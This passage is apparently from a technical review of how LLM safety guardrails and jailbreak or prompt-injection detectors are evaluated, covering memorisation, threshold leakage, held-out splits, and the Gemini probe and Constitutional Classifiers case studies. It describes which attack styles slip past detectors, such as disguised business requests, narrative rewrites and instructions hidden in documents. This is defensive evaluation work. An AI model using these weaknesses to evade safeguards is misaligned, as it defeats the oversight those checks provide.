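Writing new attacks avoids the problem of undisclosed training data, but a lower score on them may mean either that the guardrail had memorised the old prompts or just that the new ones are harder.

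Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten released guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. From the public prompts to the new ones, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that training on public benchmarks may explain the large gaps, but accepts that the test can't prove it.

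Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guardrail that never flagged anything would therefore score about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of more than 30 points without any memorisation. Young's totals give only a range for the share of attacks each guardrail caught, because they don't show how each one did on the ten new harmless prompts.

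| Guardrail | Reported fall in accuracy (points) | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard's gap almost disappears because it caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets. Its accuracy fell because the new set had fewer harmless prompts for it to classify correctly. Qwen3Guard's gap remains above 50 points, so the different mix of attacks and harmless prompts can't explain it.

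The guardrails may do worse on the new prompts than on the public ones because the new prompts are harder. One of the public prompts asks for a script that hijacks someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency undetected. In one of the new prompts, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. That request contains nothing overtly harmful, and a real vendor might send it. On the 28 new prompts with a business setting, the ten guardrails were wrong 96.8% of the time. When guardrails from several companies nearly all fail on the same prompts, the most likely reason is that the prompts are hard or their labels are debatable.

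*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a later comparison of 33 guardrails and general-purpose models used as guardrails, supports the same conclusion. On its strict setting, Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of 1,100 plainly harmful requests, with an FPR of 0.0%. About 420 of the requests came from published datasets, and the team wrote or generated the other 680. Even if Qwen3Guard caught every published request, it must have caught about 92% of the rest. It can evidently recognise new requests when the harm is plain, so the disguises in Young's prompts probably account for more of its fall than memorisation does.

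Granite Guardian's small gap isn't a strong reason to choose it either. It blocked 25.7% of harmless prompts, while Qwen3Guard got only 8.8% of them wrong, so the two were not working at comparable thresholds. Granite Guardian also labeled just 12.5% of the attacks safe, but for more than a third of them it apparently gave no verdict that Young's software could read, and these counted as errors.

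A third set of prompts would separate the two explanations. Suppose a guardrail's TPR is P on public attacks, M on new attacks written to match the public ones in style and topic, and N on new attacks in a new style. Then

P − N = (P − M) + (M − N).

The first difference on the right estimates the effect of memorisation, and the second estimates the effect of the new style. Young's test measures only their sum.

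### A claim of memorisation that doesn't hold up

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger fall. ProtectAI v2, a released detector, had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for them, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They take this as evidence that the detector had memorised public attacks and could not generalise to attacks published after its release.

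The first problem is that the two sets contain different kinds of prompts. The 50 prompts include prompt injections and jailbreaks. The harmful prompts in JBB-Behaviors are plain requests, such as the one for the cryptocurrency script, with no exploit or injected instruction. According to Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* documentation, ProtectAI v2 sorts text into "no injection" and "injection detected". "No injection" is therefore the correct label for the JBB-Behaviors requests, and the detector gave it to about 199 of the 200.

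The dates don't support the claim either. Protect AI's *NEW to LLM Guard* announcement introduces v2 as the successor to a model from November 2023, and Liu dates v2 to 2024. JBB-Behaviors also appeared in 2024, so the years alone don't show which came first. About half of its requests come from earlier collections, and some of those collections date from 2023, before v2.

The perfect score is also poor evidence of memorisation, because a detector that had learned what injections usually look like could have scored just as well. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may have reproduced well-known attacks, but they do not report searching ProtectAI v2's training data for the 50 prompts.

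Finally, the 0.000 can't be what the results table calls it, the best F1 at any threshold. A detector that flagged all 200 requests would catch every harmful one and be right half the time, for an F1 of

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667.

Any detector can reach that baseline with a low enough threshold, so the 0.000 must come from a fixed threshold. The baseline is also a useful comparison for the team's own guardrail, GuardNet, whose best F1 on this benchmark was 0.714, with a false positive rate of 53%.

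ProtectAI v2 may well be weak against unfamiliar attacks, but Liu's results are much better evidence of this. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 0.5% of the injections in AgentDojo, 0.7% in BIPIA and 10.1% in τ-bench. These attacks are at least prompt injections, although they arrive inside documents and tool outputs.

### Private test sets

Once a test set is public, anyone can train on it, deliberately or by accident. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partial solution called emerging failure tests, which are small test sets for recently discovered problems, including new kinds of jailbreak. Evaluators would collect examples from research papers, online forums and vulnerability reports, and generate variants of them. Independent organisations would keep some of the sets private and run the tests themselves. As a problem became well known, its test could join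 the established public ones.

The proposal rightly focuses on how a guardrail handles a failure its developer didn't know about, but Dorn and colleagues did not build the proposed tests. Their first dataset was a different type, made from records of AI agents playing text adventures. BELLS-O, the successor project, has many new prompts, but its own jailbreak set applies 13 known techniques to them. The team also shares its four datasets with approved users, so developers could train later guardrails on them.

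*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports a test on 156 Russian conversations that the developers set aside before they began and used only once, to score the finished guardrail. It caught 91.0% of the attacks but also flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies, an FPR of 56%, compared with 4% and 19% on two sets that had guided development. Many of the harmless replies continued a role-play without giving any harmful content, which probably made them unusually difficult. Still, an operator of a role-play service would want to know about this problem, which the other sets did not reveal. Outsiders cannot check that the developers used the set only once, which is a good reason for a third party to hold it.

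A guardrail can score too high on new prompts if a related model wrote them. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful requests, well ahead of the other guardrails. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious because they had used another Mistral model to generate some of the requests. They had a model not otherwise used in the test reword the 380 generated requests, and the score fell to 94%, while no other guardrail's score changed much. If the whole drop came from those 380 requests, detection on them fell by about 9 points. Evaluators who generate attacks with a language model should therefore avoid models related to the guardrails they are testing, or use several generators and compare the results.

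Private prompts don't stay private for long, most obviously because people publish them. Ming and colleagues built their tests of new threats from real traffic and kept them separate from their training data, but then released all nine sets.

Testing a guardrail that runs on its vendor's servers also reveals every test prompt to the vendor. An evaluator can divide the private set into batches, keeping prompts that share an exploit together, and record which vendor has received which batch. If the evaluator reports a missed attack so that the vendor can fix it, the evaluator should stop testing that vendor with any prompt that uses the same exploit, since retraining on one may be enough to catch the rest.

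Choosing the guardrail that scores highest on a private set also uses up the set, because the winner's score tends to overstate its true performance. Suppose a buyer tests fifteen guardrails on 100 attacks, and each has a true TPR of 80%. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 87% on average, purely by luck. The buyer can get an unbiased estimate by retesting the winner on attacks that weren't used to choose it.

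## Setting thresholds, choosing harmless prompts and stating uncertainty

A buyer who picks the highest-scoring of fifteen guardrails gets an inflated estimate of its performance. A developer can inflate a single guardrail's score in the same way, even if no held-out attack enters the training data. Suppose a guardrail catches 40% of held-out multi-turn attacks. The developer lowers the threshold slightly, sees the figure rise to 60%, and publishes that. Because the developer chose the threshold using these attacks, 60% is probably too high for unseen attacks.

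Small changes to a threshold can have large effects. On Llama-2, MTK's results for the optimised-string attacks clustered just below the threshold, so someone who had seen them could have turned a failure into a perfect score by lowering it slightly.

Choosing when to stop training can leak in the same way. Over several passes through the training data, a guardrail may first get better at unfamiliar attacks, then worse as it fits the training attacks more closely. A developer who checks the held-out family after every pass and keeps the best version has tuned the guardrail to that family.

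*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures this kind of leak in image classification. Let V(h) be a model's accuracy on validation data with settings h, let T(h) be its accuracy on the test group, and let h* be the settings with the highest V. The leak is

max_h T(h) − T(h*).

Suppose three versions of a guardrail score 90%, 92% and 91% on validation attacks and 60%, 55% and 68% on test attacks. A developer who chooses by validation score picks the second version and reports 55%, while one who chooses by test score picks the third and reports 68%, so the leak raises the reported score by 13 points. Using more test groups makes the leak smaller, because one version is rarely the best on all of them.

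Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, call selection on the test group "oracle" selection and don't accept it as a valid way to benchmark. When they report it, they allow each method only 20 evaluations on the test group and no early stopping. The leak from the test group can be large enough to create apparent progress. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that most of the gains from specialised methods on a benchmark of coloured digits vanished once the test group was no longer used for selection.

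### Choosing on other groups, then freezing

The remedy is to make every choice on groups that are absent from the test set:

1. Divide the attack families and the harmless sources into training, validation and test groups, with no group in more than one set.
2. Train several versions of the guardrail on the training groups.
3. Choose the version and the stopping point by the TPR on the validation attacks at a fixed FPR.
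4. Set the threshold on the harmless validation prompts. For an FPR of 1% and 2,000 prompts, it is the score that only 20 of them exceed.
5. Record the version and the threshold, then run the test set once.

In leave-one-family-out testing, the developer repeats all five steps for each family, so each guardrail has its own threshold, chosen without the family it is tested on.

Some developers retrain the chosen version with the validation groups added. They then need to set a new threshold, using harmless prompts that are still outside the training data, because the retrained guardrail's scores may fall on a different scale. *PIDS-Bench* trained one prompt-injection detector five times, changing only the random seed, and the chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Each threshold was chosen to maximise F1 on validation data, but F1 barely changed over much of that range, so very different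 thresholds performed almost equally well. A rule based on the FPR is better defined, and it controls the error that operators have to plan for.

Choosing a model by its scores on unfamiliar groups keeps the test uncontaminated, but it doesn't reliably produce a better model. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, compared two ways to choose among 64 settings for image classifiers. The first picked the setting that scored best on a random fifth of the images from the familiar groups. The second took the 16 best settings by that measure and picked the one with the best and most consistent scores on left-out groups. Over 14 test groups, the second method did better on five and worse on nine, with an average difference of 0.1 points in its favour (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0).

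Many evaluations follow the remedy only in part. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) chose each detector's version and threshold on validation data and froze both before using three outside test sets of jailbreaks and injections. But it took the TPR at an FPR of 1% from each test set's own curve, which amounts to choosing a new threshold with that set's harmless prompts. The validation set was too small to provide a threshold for an FPR of 1%, because it had only 41 harmless prompts and a single false alarm would be an FPR of 2.4%.

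*Passing the Test You Trained On* also sets its thresholds for a 1% FPR on the same harmless prompts it uses for testing, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. Chance adds little to this advantage when there are hundreds of harmless prompts. The bigger problem is that an operator has to choose a threshold before the traffic arrives, and this method can't show whether that threshold would still give a 1% FPR on that traffic.

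### Thresholds set on one source and used on another

Tehabsim and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They evaluated four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activity, and a simpler filter for improbable text, on four chat models and twelve attack families. They set each threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a set of instructions written for training chatbots. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users.

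MTK's FPR on ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, another collection from real users, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above 5%. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little, so mislabelled attacks don't seem to explain the high rates. With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, an FPR of up to about 9% could be due to chance, but most of the results were above that.

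The Dolly thresholds also made the detectors look far better at catching attacks. These are four of the combinations:

| Detector and chat model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe, Mistral | 30.4% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| Linear probe, Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |
| Linear probe, Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
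| GradSafe, Llama-2 | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |

On Mistral, more than half of GradSafe's apparent detection rate depended on a threshold that would have blocked three in ten harmless prompts from real users. When thresholds were set to a stricter limit, blocking at most 1% of such prompts, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

The thresholds failed partly because of a leak through the harmless data. MTK and the linear probe both use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so new Dolly prompts get unusually low scores, and a threshold set on them is too low for prompts from other sources. Removing exact duplicates did not prevent this. The leak can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe doesn't use Dolly and its thresholds failed too. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly.

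In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas ran a similar test in June 2026 on three released prompt-injection detectors. Biswas set each detector's threshold to give an FPR of 1% on the harmless prompts in deepset, a dataset whose injections are typed directly, and then froze it. The other harmless text came from the emails and tables in BIPIA and from NotInject, whose prompts contain words typical of injections. "Hijacks" are instructions hidden in BIPIA's documents that change the form of the model's output, for example by making it answer in code.

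| Detector | Harmless flagged: deepset | Harmless flagged: BIPIA | Harmless flagged: NotInject | Missed: deepset injections | Missed: hijacks | Missed: jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 1.0% | 39.7% | 46.0% | 54.8% | 69.3% | 13.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.0% | 14.5% | 19.2% | 53.2% | 69.3% | 1.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 1.0% | 2.7% | 13.0% | 83.7% | 96.7% | 8.3% |

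The detectors' scores are supposed to be probabilities that a text is an attack. For the attacks each detector missed, the average implied probability that the text was safe was between 0.99 and 1.00. Biswas acknowledges that the thresholds partly force this result. The thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so every missed attack scored below 0.028. Still, the missed attacks scored only about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, so an operator who sent borderline cases to a human reviewer would not have caught most of them.

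Calibration error, a standard measure of how far stated probabilities are from true frequencies, can miss this problem. When the larger Prompt Guard was tested on harmful instructions hidden in documents, its calibration error was 0.06 across all texts but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The overall error was low because 778 of the 838 texts were harmless and most of them correctly received low scores.

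Resetting the threshold helps only if the detector tends to score attacks higher than harmless text. ProtectAI v2 had an AUROC of 0.42 on the hijacks, which is worse than guessing. When Biswas reset the detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents, the detector missed 99.3% of the hijacks, so it would need different training. A general-purpose language model, asked whether each text contained an injection, had an AUROC of 0.91 on the same task. It missed 80.5% of the hijacks at its frozen threshold, but its FPR there was only 0.1%, so a lower threshold could catch many of the hijacks it missed.

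Goehausen and Sousa report a much better result with a fixed threshold, though this was a developer's test of its own product, Gate AI. They used one threshold for all 16 benchmarks, choosing the one with the highest F1 among those with a pooled FPR of at most 1%. It caught 95.4% of attacks. Without the FPR limit, the best threshold caught 98.9% but had an FPR of 4.2%. Because the limit applies only to the pooled FPR, individual benchmarks can exceed it, as NotInject did with an FPR of 2.7%.

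The test is less independent than the fixed threshold suggests. The main scores come from random splits, so the detector had trained on prompts from every benchmark. The paper is also inconsistent about how the threshold was chosen. One passage describes a search over the same predictions that produced the scores, and another describes separate validation data. If the search used the same predictions, the 1% FPR was a condition for choosing the threshold rather than a test result.

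### Choosing the harmless prompts

Developers often hold out attacks carefully but split the harmless prompts at random. *PIDS-Bench* shows why sources of harmless prompts need to be held out too. Its best detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. Among harmless prompts that discuss security or give instructions to a model, it flagged 48.1% of the 600 written for the benchmark and 31.4% of the 872 taken from public collections.

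The researchers then added 419 harmless prompts to the training data, written in a similar way to the 600. The FPR on the 600 dropped to 0.1%, but on the public prompts it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. A developer who tested only on the 600 would have concluded that the problem was solved.

The public prompts came from three collections. The detector flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS, which was absent from its training data, compared with 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly, both of which had supplied rewritten training prompts. The collections also differ in style. Command-like wording explained more of the false alarms than the source did, but the source also had an effect of its own.

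Harmless test prompts should also match the attacks in length, format and topic, so that a guardrail can't separate the two by something irrelevant:

- **Length.** A developer can check this by computing the AUROC for length alone, as in the test of transformed prompts. It should be near 0.5.
- **Format.** The *PIDS-Bench* researchers took some of the difficult harmless prompts and wrapped them in a data format, padded them with other text, or gave them an official-sounding opening. The best detector flagged 81% of the results, compared with 38% of the full set of prompts they had drawn from.
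- **Topic.** If every attack mentions weapons and every harmless prompt asks for a recipe, a guardrail may flag a question about how museums store old swords. The subject also matters when nothing in the text is suspicious. In *PIDS-Bench*, a word-frequency classifier flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts and no medical ones.

Matched prompts are poor for setting the threshold because they are much harder to classify than ordinary traffic. When Biswas set ProtectAI v2's threshold on NotInject's prompts instead of deepset's, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 13.6% to 94.7%. Developers should therefore set the threshold and estimate the overall FPR on ordinary traffic, preferably from the service the guardrail will protect. They can then use matched prompts to test whether the guardrail can tell attacks from harmless text that resembles them.

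### How many groups stand behind the score

Test prompts from the same group tend to succeed or fail together, so a large test set can contain little information. MTK's test data include 500 optimised-string attacks that all share one request and one construction. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept these prompts fixed on Mistral and redrew only MTK's reference prompts, the share of attacks caught ranged from 0% to 100%. Varying the request made little difference on Llama-2 or the other three chat models, so the prompts evidently behave alike because they share an exploit.

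Suppose a developer tests a guardrail on ten held-out families of 100 prompts each. It catches 95% of the attacks in five families and 45% in the other five, for an average of 70%. Treating the 1,000 prompts as independent gives a 95% interval of

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.028,

or about 3 points either way. Treating the ten families as the sample gives a very different answer. The standard deviation of the ten family scores is 26.4 points, and the multiplier for a sample of ten is 2.26, so the interval is

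2.26 × 26.4 / √10 = 18.9,

or about 19 points either way. The average TPR could then plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 89%.

The narrow interval is roughly right for a claim about these ten families, but the developer needs the wide one for a claim about attack families in general. Even the wide interval assumes that the ten families are like a random sample of those the guardrail will meet, which is optimistic when attackers can look for the guardrail's weaknesses. It also doesn't predict the score on the next family, which on this evidence is about as likely to be near 45% as near 95%.

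Collecting more prompts from the same families doesn't help much. With 1,000 prompts per family, the narrow interval would shrink to about 1 point either way, but the wide one would stay at 19 points. With 40 families and the same spread of scores, the wide interval would shrink to about 8 points.

Published intervals are usually the narrow kind. Goehausen and Sousa compute theirs by repeatedly resampling prompts within each of their 16 benchmarks, so the intervals describe uncertainty about those benchmarks only. Tehabsim and colleagues state that their intervals don't cover unseen kinds of attack. Resampling whole families is better, but the intervals are still too narrow when there are few families. In the example with ten families, it would give about 55% to 85%.

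Repeating the training with different random seeds doesn't add groups either. Zaveri trained each chosen model five times, averaged the results within each test group, and treated the outcome as 14 observations, not 70.

The difference between two guardrails' scores on the same families can be more precise than either score alone. The developer subtracts one guardrail's score from the other's within each family and computes the interval from those ten differences. If the second guardrail is 3 to 5 points better in every family, the evidence for an improvement is strong, even though each guardrail's average is uncertain by 19 points.

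The FPR needs an interval as well, especially when a test produces no false alarms. If the true FPR is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent harmless prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

Zero false alarms in 3,000 harmless prompts shows, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is at most about 0.1%. With zero in 300 prompts, the upper limit is about 1%, which is too loose for an operator who needs 0.1%. The calculation applies only to traffic like the test prompts, and 3,000 prompts from a few dozen users would support a weaker claim.

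### The minimum to report

Readers need to know which prompts the developer left out of the test, as well as which ones it included. Some developers test only on attacks that worked against a chat model, and they often use an automated judge to decide which attacks worked. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six such judges with human labels on 400 responses, and the judges' F1 scores ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. Two developers who start with the same attacks but use different judges can therefore end up with different test sets.

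The number of times anyone consulted the test set should include runs that the developer later discarded, since those results could have influenced the final version. The table gives a minimal report for the invented guardrail with ten held-out families:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Groups | Ten attack families of 100 prompts each; no family or payload also appears in training or validation |
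| Exclusions | 62 prompts of unknown family; 140 that failed against the chat model, according to a named judge |
| Threshold rule | The score that 10 of 20,000 harmless validation prompts exceeded, fixed before the test |
| False alarms | None in 3,000 prompts from a separate source, so an FPR of at most about 0.1% on similar traffic |
| Score per group | Each family by name, five at 95% and five at 45% |
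| Average | 70%, with an interval of 51% to 89% based on families |
| Worst group | 45%, based on 100 prompts |
| Times the test set was consulted | Twice; the first run exposed a fault in the decoding step, and the report gives both results |

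## Which splits predict performance on new attacks

The same guardrail might catch 97% of attacks on a random split, 85% on held-out datasets and 60% on held-out families. The 60% figure comes from the hardest test, but it will be far too pessimistic if most attackers keep reusing old exploits. A developer needs a split with high predictive validity, meaning that scores on it accurately predict scores on attacks that appear later.

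### Checking a split against later attacks

A developer can measure predictive validity with a back-test, which acts out the forecast from an earlier date:

1. Choose a cut-off date and several guardrails. Set aside every prompt and label that became available after that date.
2. For each kind of split, train each guardrail on the training part of the older data, set its threshold for a fixed FPR, and record its TPR on the test part.
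3. Train a final version of each guardrail on all the older data, set its threshold for the same FPR, and freeze it.
4. Run the final versions on attacks whose exploits were first seen after the cut-off, and record their TPRs.
5. Compare the scores from step 2 with those from step 4, then repeat with other cut-offs.

As in any split by date, the language model underneath each guardrail has to predate the cut-off too.

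The comparison needs two measures, because a split can get the order of the guardrails right and their level wrong, or the reverse. Kendall's rank correlation measures the order. For the level, let sᵢ be guardrail i's score on the split and fᵢ its score on later attacks. With m guardrails, the mean error is

(1/m) Σᵢ (sᵢ − fᵢ),

which is positive when the split is too optimistic. Here is an invented example with five guardrails and two splits. All the scores are TPRs at the same FPR.

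| Guardrail | Split X | Split Y | Later attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 45% | 70% |
| B | 97% | 55% | 60% |
| C | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| E | 84% | 40% | 30% |
| Rank correlation with later attacks | 0.8 | 0 | – |
| Mean error (points) | +42 | 0 | – |

Split X orders nine of the ten pairs of guardrails correctly but overestimates the TPR by 42 points on average. Split Y matches the average TPR exactly but orders only five pairs correctly. A buyer using X would choose B, the second-best guardrail, while a buyer using Y would choose D, the second-worst. Y's average TPR is more useful to an operator who wants to know how many attacks will get through.

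Split X could still be more useful than Y. Subtracting 42 points from each of X's scores leaves an average error of 8.4 points per guardrail, compared with 12 for Y, whose errors are large but cancel out. But the developer would have to estimate the 42 points from an earlier cut-off and assume that the bias had stayed the same.

The sample of five guardrails is also so small that a split with no predictive value would reach a rank correlation of 0.8 or more about 4% of the time. Even for a single cut-off, the back-test takes 130 training runs: 125 to cover five guardrails, five kinds of split and five folds per split, plus five for the final versions.

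### Indirect evidence

Nobody appears to have published a back-test for guardrails that compares several kinds of split on the same data and checks them against later attacks, so all the evidence for preferring one split to another is indirect. Fomin, for instance, found gaps of 8 to 16.5 points between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing, but those gaps don't show which split better predicts performance on future attacks. Piet and colleagues tested detectors on later jailbreaks, but their published comparison covers ways of retraining rather than kinds of split.

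The nearest thing to a back-test is in the results of Ming and colleagues, who ran eight openly released guardrails on six public benchmarks as well as on the six threats that got past Sangfor's guardrail between April and June 2026. Averaging their F1 scores gives the following:

| Guardrail | Public benchmarks | Three jailbreak techniques | Three harmful topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.4 | 84.6 | 61.2 |
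| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 86.9 | 69.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.6 | 85.8 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84.7 | 80.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 83.2 | 77.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.2 | 60.0 | 32.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.2 | 39.8 | 24.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 37.9 | 25.3 | 7.6 |

The public benchmarks overestimated guardrail performance by about 11 points on the jailbreak techniques and 40 points on the harmful topics. They were better at predicting how the guardrails ranked on the jailbreak techniques, with 24 of the 28 pairs in the same order and a rank correlation of 0.71.

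Most of that agreement comes from the bottom three guardrails, which Ming and colleagues say cope poorly with the mix of Chinese and English in these tests. A buyer would probably have ruled them out already. Among the other five, six of the ten pairs rank in the same order on the benchmarks as on the jailbreak techniques, and four rank in the opposite order, a correlation of only 0.2. The benchmarks could identify the weak guardrails but were little help in choosing among the rest.

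This falls short of a real back-test. The benchmarks are fixed public collections instead of splits of each guardrail's own training data, and some of the guardrails may have trained on them. F1 also depends on the share of attacks in each test set, so part of the drop in F1 may be unrelated to novelty. The threats are not a representative sample of future attacks, because Ming and colleagues picked ones that a guardrail had already missed.

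Rankings carried over even less in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, where correlations between prompt-injection benchmarks ranged from 0.01 to 0.31. Safety tests of whole models have the same problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that three benchmarks for AI agents ranked the same 18 models differently.

In a small study, again of prompt injection, Akhi compares results on two splits with results on an outside test. The detector caught every attack on the random split and 65.7% on the split that held out three attack types. On the outside test, 60 human-written injections from the public deepset collection, it caught 22.2%. Both splits overestimated the detection rate on the outside test, but the stricter split came closer. Because the deepset collection dates from 2023, this test shows how well the detector handles a change from synthetic to human writing, not a change over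 time.

The ranking didn't carry over well there either. ProtectAI v2 was 14.7 points more accurate than its predecessor on Akhi's held-out split, yet it caught 22 of the 60 human-written injections while its predecessor caught 25. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the outside test didn't show the large advantage seen on the held-out split.

The choice of split can also determine which detector ranks higher. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, two network intrusion detectors scored almost the same on a split by date, but one led by 32 points on a split that held out whole types of attack.

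### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for several degrees of novelty side by side. The team trained probes on the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with language models that it simply prompted to judge each request. Google used the findings when it deployed such probes.

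They used some kinds of prompt for training, validation and testing, and others only for testing. No kind appeared only in validation, and no individual prompt appeared in more than one set. The table gives the error rates for the probe they selected for further study and for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge. The middle column applies to the probe.

| Kind of prompt | Role | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
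|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Short, ordinary | Training, validation, test | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, about security | Training, test | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Many turns, about security | Training, test | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long, about code | Test only | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short, ordinary | Training, validation, test | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Many turns | Training, test | 26.3% | 13.5% |
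| Very long | Test only | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Existing jailbreaks | Test only | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming | Test only | 42.5% | 20.6% |

The last two rows are the most informative. Both kinds of attack were absent from training and validation, and both start from ordinary attacks like those in the test set. The team created the existing jailbreaks by applying a list of published techniques to those attacks. For the automated red-teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a narrative, and a second check confirmed that the rewritten attack still drew a harmful answer.

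The probe missed fewer attacks when they used existing jailbreaks than when they were in plain form. On the rewritten attacks, it missed about 18 times as many. A developer who tested only on existing jailbreaks would therefore overestimate how well the probe handles unseen ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that a language model can reword the request itself, which is how Alotaibi and Ahmed explained a similar result.

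The two test-only sets would also have led to different choices of classifier. The ten classifiers with the lowest overall error all flagged between 0.1% and 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts. Among these ten, the rank correlation between miss rates on existing jailbreaks and on automated red-teaming was −0.36, so classifiers that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Miss rates on ordinary attacks predicted the red-teaming results better, with a rank correlation of 0.40. With only ten classifiers, several of them variants of one design, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Still, these results don't suggest that holding out published jailbreaks helps a developer pick the guardrail that will do best against newly written ones.

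Attacks can also be new to a guardrail because of their length. A simple linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of very long ones, in which the request sits among up to a million tokens of code. None of the five splits in this reference isolates length, so a developer whose users send long documents has to test for it separately. The selected probe missed only 3.0% of long attacks, but the team designed it to fix this weakness, so the result is less independent than the "test only" label suggests.

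Kramár and colleagues also show that a familiar validation set can be a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar attacks. They trained each probe design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. Averaged over ten designs, this gave about a third of the improvement they would have got by picking the seed that did best on the test sets. Part of the difference is luck, because the best of 100 test scores overstates how well that probe would do on new data. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might narrow the gap.

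The 42.5% miss rate depends heavily on the threshold. The team chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of errors on the validation data. Under an earlier weighting, which counted missed attacks one-fifth as heavily, the same probe missed 69.6% of the red-teaming set. They changed the weighting because too many attacks were getting through. If they saw this in the test results, the change leaked a little information from the test set into the choice of threshold.

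The study doesn't divide attacks by date, so it can't show how the probes perform over time. Its red-teaming set also doesn't test them against an adaptive attacker, although the paper calls the set "adaptive". An earlier version let the attacking model learn from up to ten attempts, but this did no better than repeating the first attempt, so the team used a single rewrite instead.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

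Anthropic's guardrail has faced both a held-out test and a great many human attackers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version, which checks prompts and answers with separate classifiers. Their main concern is universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that draw detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a subject. The results of three tests were as follows:

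| Test | System | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks, including 5,681 with techniques absent from training | Improved version for chemical weapons | Under 5% succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers |
| Bounty programme with about 183 active participants | Prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic | None of 113 reports answered all ten target questions, even in half the detail of an unguarded model |
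| Public challenge with 339 participants | Demonstration version | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to The Decoder. Anthropic reports on its page about the classifiers that the system held for five days and that participants sent more than 300,000 messages in all.

These results can't be used to measure the error in the automated score, because each row covers a different system. The prototype in the bounty programme refused too much ordinary traffic to be usable, and those refusals must have made it harder to break.

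The rows also measure different things. The automated score is the share of attempts that succeed, while the challenge shows whether anyone among hundreds of people finds a method that works throughout. Even when the success rate per attempt is low, someone may still find such a method. If the classifiers had blocked all 5,681 of the unfamiliar attacks, the true success rate could still have been 0.05% by the 3/n rule, or about 160 successes in 300,000 similar attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) concludes more generally that once a failure is rare enough, no fixed benchmark of practical size can give strong evidence that a system is safe from it.

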